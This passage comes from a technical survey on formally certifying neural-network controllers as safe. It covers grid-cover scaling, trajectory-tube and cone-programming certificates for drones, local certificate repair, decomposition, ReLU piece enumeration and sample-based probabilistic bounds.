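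Without cell counts, we can extrapolate from the larger runs only by using their running times. Going from the cartpole to the quadrotor added two variables and multiplied the time by 38. Going from the quadrotor to the arm added two more and multiplied it by 68. If every two additional variables multiplied the time by 68, the same method would need about 27 days for ten variables and five years for 12. This trend is weakly supported, because it rests on only three systems, which also differ in controller, region and excluded ball. Still, Wei and colleagues describe verification in much higher dimensions as an open problem.

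## What can be certified when a full cover is out of reach

The published runs stop at eight state variables, and a full cover with twelve would take years even with a generous margin. For larger systems, a designer can certify fewer states, use information beyond samples and a slope bound, or accept a probabilistic guarantee.

### A ball around the current state

A running system occupies one state at a time, so a program can certify a small ball around that state and repeat the check as the system moves. Li and colleagues' trajectory bound works this way.

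From the current state $\bar x_0$, the program simulates the learned policy for $T$ steps without disturbance and records the states $\bar x_t$ and the inputs. Suppose that the real system starts anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of $\bar x_0$ and receives the same inputs, while a disturbance no larger than $\varepsilon_d$ acts on it at every step. If the dynamics have constant $L_x$ in the state and $L_d$ in the disturbance, each step multiplies the existing deviation by at most $L_x$ and adds at most $L_d\varepsilon_d$. After $t$ steps the deviation is at most

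$$\Delta_t = L_x^t\,\varepsilon + \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} L_x^\tau L_d\,\varepsilon_d .$$

The balls of radius $\Delta_t$ around the simulated states form an error tube that contains every possible trajectory. Let $r$ again be positive only inside the target and $c$ only where the system satisfies the constraints, with Lipschitz constants $L_r$ and $L_c$. Then every state $x$ in the starting ball has

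$$V(x) \;\ge\; \max_{t \le T}\,\min\Big\{\gamma^t\big(r(\bar x_t) - L_r\Delta_t\big),\ \min_{\tau\le t}\gamma^\tau\big(c(\bar x_\tau) - L_c\Delta_\tau\big)\Big\}.$$

If the right side is positive, the whole tube lies inside the target at some step and satisfies the constraints until then. The policy's Lipschitz constant doesn't appear, because the inputs are fixed in advance. For the same reason, however, the tube doesn't account for any feedback that would correct deviations.

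The tube can also be much too wide. In the drone-racing problem, one drone has to overtake a rival and pass within 0.3 metres of the centre of a gate, and the rival's acceleration is uncertain by 0.1 m/s². In a simplified version where both drones respond directly to acceleration commands, with steps of 0.1 seconds, $L_x$ is about 1.051 and $L_d$ about 0.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the tube's radius after 15 steps is 0.43, so it no longer fits through the gate. Yet the overtaking drone's sideways position can be off by only 0.18, because only the rival's acceleration is uncertain.

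Li and colleagues' second method avoids much of this waste. It describes the set of possible trajectories by linear upper and lower bounds on each coordinate of the next state and by the limits on the starting error and the disturbances. It then finds the lowest value of each target and constraint function over that set by second-order cone programming, a form of convex optimization that allows limits on the lengths of vectors. The dynamics in the simplified example are linear, so the method would find the exact figure of 0.18. The method takes longer to compute than the tube.

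The computation per check grows only polynomially with the state dimension and the number of steps. Li and colleagues report that both methods run in real time, at 10 checks a second, on the 12-variable drone problem with 15 steps and the 10-variable highway problem with 30 steps. Each check covers a ball of radius 0.1, so it also allows for an error of up to 0.1 in the measured state.

In simulation, their own policy never failed from the sets certified by cone programming. Policies from other reinforcement-learning methods succeeded from only 96.7 and 99.5 percent of the certified drone states, and from 88.5 to 94.5 percent of the certified highway states. The certificate shows that particular inputs work from a state, so a policy that chooses different inputs can still fail from that state.

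They also flew real drones from 50 starting states in the certified set. The racing drone overtook its rival every time, excluding a few crashes that they attributed to low batteries or motion-capture failures. As a statistical test alone, 50 successes in 50 trials give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 6 percent. The proof rules out any failure, but only for the modelled system, which doesn't include the batteries or the motion-capture cameras.

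The certified sets that Li and colleagues plot for the drones are slices of the 12-dimensional space. They don't list the values of the variables they held fixed in that plot. In the starting states for the hardware tests, only the racing drone's position varies. The other nine variables are fixed, with the racing drone's velocity at (0, 0.7, 0), the rival's position at (0.4, −2.2, 0) and the rival's velocity at (0, 0.3, 0). Li and colleagues drew those starting states from the plotted set, so the plot probably shows the same slice.

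They give no bounds for the full region. If every free variable has a range of width 2, their radius of 0.1 gives the same cubic-grid counts as before:

| Free variables | Balls | Time at 10 checks a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 225 | 23 seconds |
| 3 | 5,832 | 10 minutes |
| 6 | $2.4 \times 10^8$ | 9 months |
| 12 | $3.4 \times 10^{18}$ | 11 billion years |

A slice is still useful if the designer thickens it slightly. With 841 balls instead of 225, every state of a two-variable slice is within 0.05 of a ball's centre. The balls also contain all states up to 0.087 from the slice, measured across the other ten directions combined.

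A designer who relies on checks during operation does not know in advance where they will pass. The system has no fallback until one check has passed. After that, if a later check fails, the system can finish the last certified sequence of inputs, which works under every permitted disturbance.

### Recertifying only what changed

When a new obstacle appears in the path of a certified system, most of the old proof remains valid. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw a box around the obstacle, keep the old function $V$ and the old policy outside it, and look for a new function $V_{\text{new}}$ inside it. Positive values of $V_{\text{new}}$ mark safe states. The function must be nonnegative wherever trajectories enter the box and negative on the obstacle, and its invariance residual must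 be nonnegative in the rest of the box.

The two functions also have to fit together where trajectories cross the edge. Let $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ be the residual parameters of the old and new functions, and let $\sigma$ be a positive number that rescales the new one. The conditions are

$$\sigma V_{\text{new}}(x^+) \ge (1-\alpha)V(x) \quad\text{for steps into the box},$$

$$V(x^+) \ge (1-\alpha')\,\sigma V_{\text{new}}(x) \quad\text{for steps out of it}.$$

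Lv and colleagues enclose the crossing states using reachability analysis, which computes a set that contains every state the system can reach. They then compare the lowest possible value of the left side with the highest possible value of the right side. $\sigma$ must be large for entering the box and small for leaving it, so there may be no value that satisfies both conditions.

To find $V_{\text{new}}$ quickly, the method reuses the hidden layers of an earlier certificate and solves only for the last layer's weights. $V_{\text{new}}$ is linear in those weights, so each condition at a grid point is a linear inequality, which the method tightens by the usual Lipschitz margin. A linear program either finds suitable weights or shows that none exist within a size limit. If none exist, the method also adjusts the policy, and as a last resort it retrains both the policy and the certificate inside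 the box.

They tested this on four benchmarks, including a pendulum and a car that has to climb out of a valley, and added obstacles one after another. The first repair took between 50 seconds and 16 minutes, and the second and third took between 11 and 86 seconds. Retraining everything from scratch finished within the two-hour limit only for the first obstacle, and only on three benchmarks. The reported average speed-up of 17.3 therefore covers only those three cases, in which repair was 22, 26 and 3.5 times faster. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2 percent lower than that of the original policy.

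The size of the box affects whether repair works and how much work it takes. On the pendulum and the car, repair failed with a box built from 60 percent of the default margin around the obstacle, presumably because trajectories had too little room to avoid it. At 80 and 100 percent the linear program was enough, and at 140 percent the method had to retrain inside the box.

In high dimensions, even a local box can need a huge number of samples. An obstacle usually blocks certain positions at every velocity, so the box has to span the full range of velocities. If the box is a quarter as wide as the state space along three position axes and just as wide along the other nine, it has 1/64 of the volume, and the 12-variable grid shrinks from $3.4 \times 10^{18}$ samples to about $5 \times 10^{16}$. Repair also works only if the original system has already been certified, so it can't supply the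 first proof.

### Splitting the system into parts

If each group of state variables has its own grid, the groups' sample counts add instead of multiplying as they would on one shared grid. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trace this kind of decomposition for barrier certificates to Sloth, Pappas and Wisniewski (2012), who verified larger systems by solving coupled subproblems (*Formal Synthesis of Barrier Certificates Using Fourier Kolmogorov-Arnold Network*).

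A basic version works as follows. Let part $i$ of the system have state $x_i$ and dynamics $x_i^+ = f_i(x_i, w_i)$, where $w_i$ contains the variables of other parts that influence it. Each part gets its own function $V_i$, which must satisfy

$$V_i\big(f_i(x_i, w_i)\big) \ge (1-\alpha)\,V_i(x_i)$$

for every $x_i$ in the part's safe set and every $w_i$ that the other parts can produce from inside theirs. This looks circular, because each part relies on the others being safe. But the argument moves forward one step at a time. If all parts are inside their sets at one step, the checks put all of them inside at the next.

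If a 12-variable system consists of four three-variable parts that don't influence each other, four grids of 5,832 samples each are enough, again with a width of 2 and a covering radius of 0.1. If two outside variables influence each part, they add two dimensions to each check, just as disturbances do. If those variables have the same range and effect as the state variables, the total rises to about 26 million samples, still far below the $3.4 \times 10^{18}$ needed for a full cover.

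The price is that the combined safe set has to be a product of the separate ones, and a safe system may have no invariant set of that shape. Consider

$$y^+ = 0.5y + 0.6z, \qquad z^+ = 0.5z - 0.6y .$$

Every step rotates the state and brings it 22 percent closer to the origin, so any disc around the origin is invariant. If $y$ and $z$ are instead checked as separate parts, with safe sets $|y| \le a$ and $|z| \le b$, the first part stays safe only if $0.6b \le 0.5a$, and the second only if $0.6a \le 0.5b$. No positive $a$ and $b$ satisfy both inequalities, so the separate checks fail for every choice of intervals.

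A product also can't express a requirement that links the parts, such as a minimum distance between two drones. A change of coordinates sometimes helps. If the drones only have to stay apart, their relative position and velocity are enough, which reduces the problem from 12 variables to six. However, these coordinates leave out the gate. They also leave out the rival's own position, which its controller depends on, so the proof has to treat the rival's whole acceleration as a disturbance. In Li and colleagues' model, that acceleration is up to 1 m/s² along each axis, but only 0.1 m/s² of it is uncertain.

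### Reading the network instead of sampling it

The lower bounds for sampling don't apply to an algorithm that reads the weights of $V$. If $V$ is a network with ReLU activations, each combination of active and inactive neurons corresponds to a region of the state space on which $V$ is linear. The two-neuron network from earlier has four such regions, so solving four small linear programs gives its exact minimum on any square, no matter how small the margin or how loose the bound on $L$.

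Some bound-propagation verifiers split on the state of a neuron instead of dividing an input box into smaller ones. They bound the network's output, and if the bound is too loose, they consider the active and inactive cases of one neuron separately. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with each neuron whose state the bounds leave undecided.

For an invariance proof in continuous time, only the pieces that meet the zero level set matter. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, prove that the set where $V \ge 0$ is invariant exactly when

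$$w_j \cdot f(x) \ge 0$$

at every boundary state $x$ of every such piece $j$. Here $w_j$ is the gradient of $V$ on the piece, and $f$ gives the rate of change of the state. The condition is both necessary and sufficient (under mild assumptions about the boundary), so a violation proves that the set isn't invariant. It also needs no margin.

The program starts from one safe and one unsafe state and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it finds a piece of the boundary. It then crosses from each piece into its neighbours until it has visited the whole connected boundary. On each piece it looks for a state that violates the condition. If the dynamics are linear, solving a linear program determines whether such a state exists. If they are nonlinear, a numerical search looks for a violation, and if it finds none, the logic solver dReal tries to prove that none exists. If dReal reports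 a possible violation, the result is inconclusive, because the violation may be a numerical error.

The running time depends strongly on the network. For a nonlinear system with six variables, the program took 6 minutes with two hidden layers of 8 neurons, 33 minutes with two layers of 10, and 8.6 hours with two layers of 12. The last run took nearly 90 times as long as the first, with eight more neurons in total. The smallest network was a valid certificate, and the program refuted the other two.

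*SEEV*, by Zhang, Qin and colleagues, covers systems with a control input, where some permitted input has to keep the state inside the set. It also lists the pieces at the boundary, but applies fast sufficient tests to each piece before solving the exact problem. It separately checks the states where several pieces meet, since a single input has to work for all of them there.

| System | $n$ | Hidden layers | Pieces at the boundary | Time |
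| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft avoiding a tree | 3 | 2 of 16 neurons | 86 | 0.41 s |
| Aircraft avoiding a tree | 3 | 1 of 128 neurons | 5,778 | 20.6 s |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 2 of 8 neurons | 2,200 | 9.8 s |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 4 of 8 neurons | 4,918 | 60.1 s |
| Eight-variable test system | 8 | 2 of 8 neurons | 73 | 0.54 s |
| Eight-variable test system | 8 | 4 of 16 neurons | 3,984 | 22.4 s |

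The eight-variable system needed fewer pieces than the six-variable one, so state dimension alone is a poor guide to running time. The designer can also reduce the number of pieces during training. Zhang, Qin and colleagues add a penalty when nearby states at the boundary activate different neurons. For a four-layer network on the spacecraft problem, a strong penalty cut the number of pieces from 6,371 to 627 without shrinking the certified part of the safe region. For a network with two layers of 16 neurons, verification timed out without the penalty, but with the strong penalty there were 13,930 pieces.

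Dimension still plays a part. A single hidden layer of $M$ neurons divides an $n$-dimensional space into at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{M}{k}$$

pieces. For 20 neurons that is 211 pieces with two variables, 60,460 with six and about 910,000 with 12. It can never exceed $2^{20}$, or about a million, so the growth with dimension levels off. But the limit rises steeply with the size of the network. With 384 neurons, as many as in the networks of Badings and colleagues, a single layer could have about $2 \times 10^{22}$ pieces at $n = 12$, which is more than the number of samples in the cubic grid. Trained networks usually have far fewer, and only some of those touch the boundary. Even so, the networks in these tests are small, and a designer who shrinks a network to make it verifiable may end up with a smaller safe set.

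A logic solver can also check the whole certificate at once, without a list of pieces, by searching the formulas for $V$ and the dynamics for a state that violates a condition. In tests by Zhang, Qin and colleagues, the solvers dReal and Z3 each ran for more than three hours without finishing on every problem where they applied, even one with two variables.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues build the certificate from sines and cosines with few parameters, which makes it easier for a solver to check. Their tool first calls the solver dReal and retrains the certificate on each counterexample dReal finds, along with nearby points. After a set number of failed rounds, such as ten, the tool switches to a Lipschitz check on a grid. They note that the solver loop may never end and that the size of the grid severely limits the Lipschitz check. The fallback is therefore useful mainly for systems with few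 variables.

### Accepting a probability of failure

A claim about the probability of failure needs far fewer samples than a full cover. Suppose that a designer has fixed the policy and that starting states come from a known distribution. A program draws $N$ of them independently and simulates each one for $T$ steps, and every run is safe. If $N \ge \ln(1/\theta)/p$, the earlier calculation for random samples shows with confidence $1-\theta$ that the failure probability is at most $p$. For $p = 0.001$ and 99 percent confidence, this takes 4,606 runs. The state dimension affects the time per simulation but not the number of runs required.

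As before, the calculation is invalid if the designer has trained on the same runs. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) deals with this by compression. Its algorithm trains a certificate on random trajectories and identifies a subset of them that would have produced the same certificate on its own. The other trajectories then serve as a test, so a smaller subset gives a stronger bound on the probability that the certificate fails for a new trajectory. The size of the subset is known only after training. The paper reports that its bounds scale well with the state dimension, whereas those of an earlier method grow exponentially with the dimension of the sample space. But a harder system may need a larger subset, which would weaken the bound.

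Their safety certificate covers a fixed number of steps $T$, which allows a weaker condition than invariance. With positive values marking safe states, $V$ may fall at every step, as long as each fall is smaller than

$$\frac{1}{T}\Big(\min_{\text{initial states}} V - \max_{\text{unsafe states}} V\Big).$$

If $V$ is at least 0.5 at the initial states and at most −0.5 at the unsafe ones, a 100-step certificate allows $V$ to fall by any amount less than 0.01 per step, but gives no guarantee after step 100.

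A full cover proves that no state in the region violates the condition. The random runs show, with a stated confidence, that a start drawn from the same distribution will probably be safe for $T$ steps. They prove nothing about any particular start, or about starts chosen by an opponent or caused by a change in the environment. Even with random starts, at $p = 0.001$, a thousand independent starts could have a 63 percent chance of at least one failure. The failing states can also lie close together, as the four-legged robot's violations could, and proving that there are none would again require a number of samples that grows exponentially with state dimension.

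Random sampling can instead estimate what share of the region is certified. Li and colleagues estimated the volume of their certified sets from 10,000 random states. At 10 checks a second, 10,000 checks take 17 minutes and give the certified share to within about one percentage point at 95 percent confidence. The share is an estimate, but each check that passes is a proof for every state in its ball.
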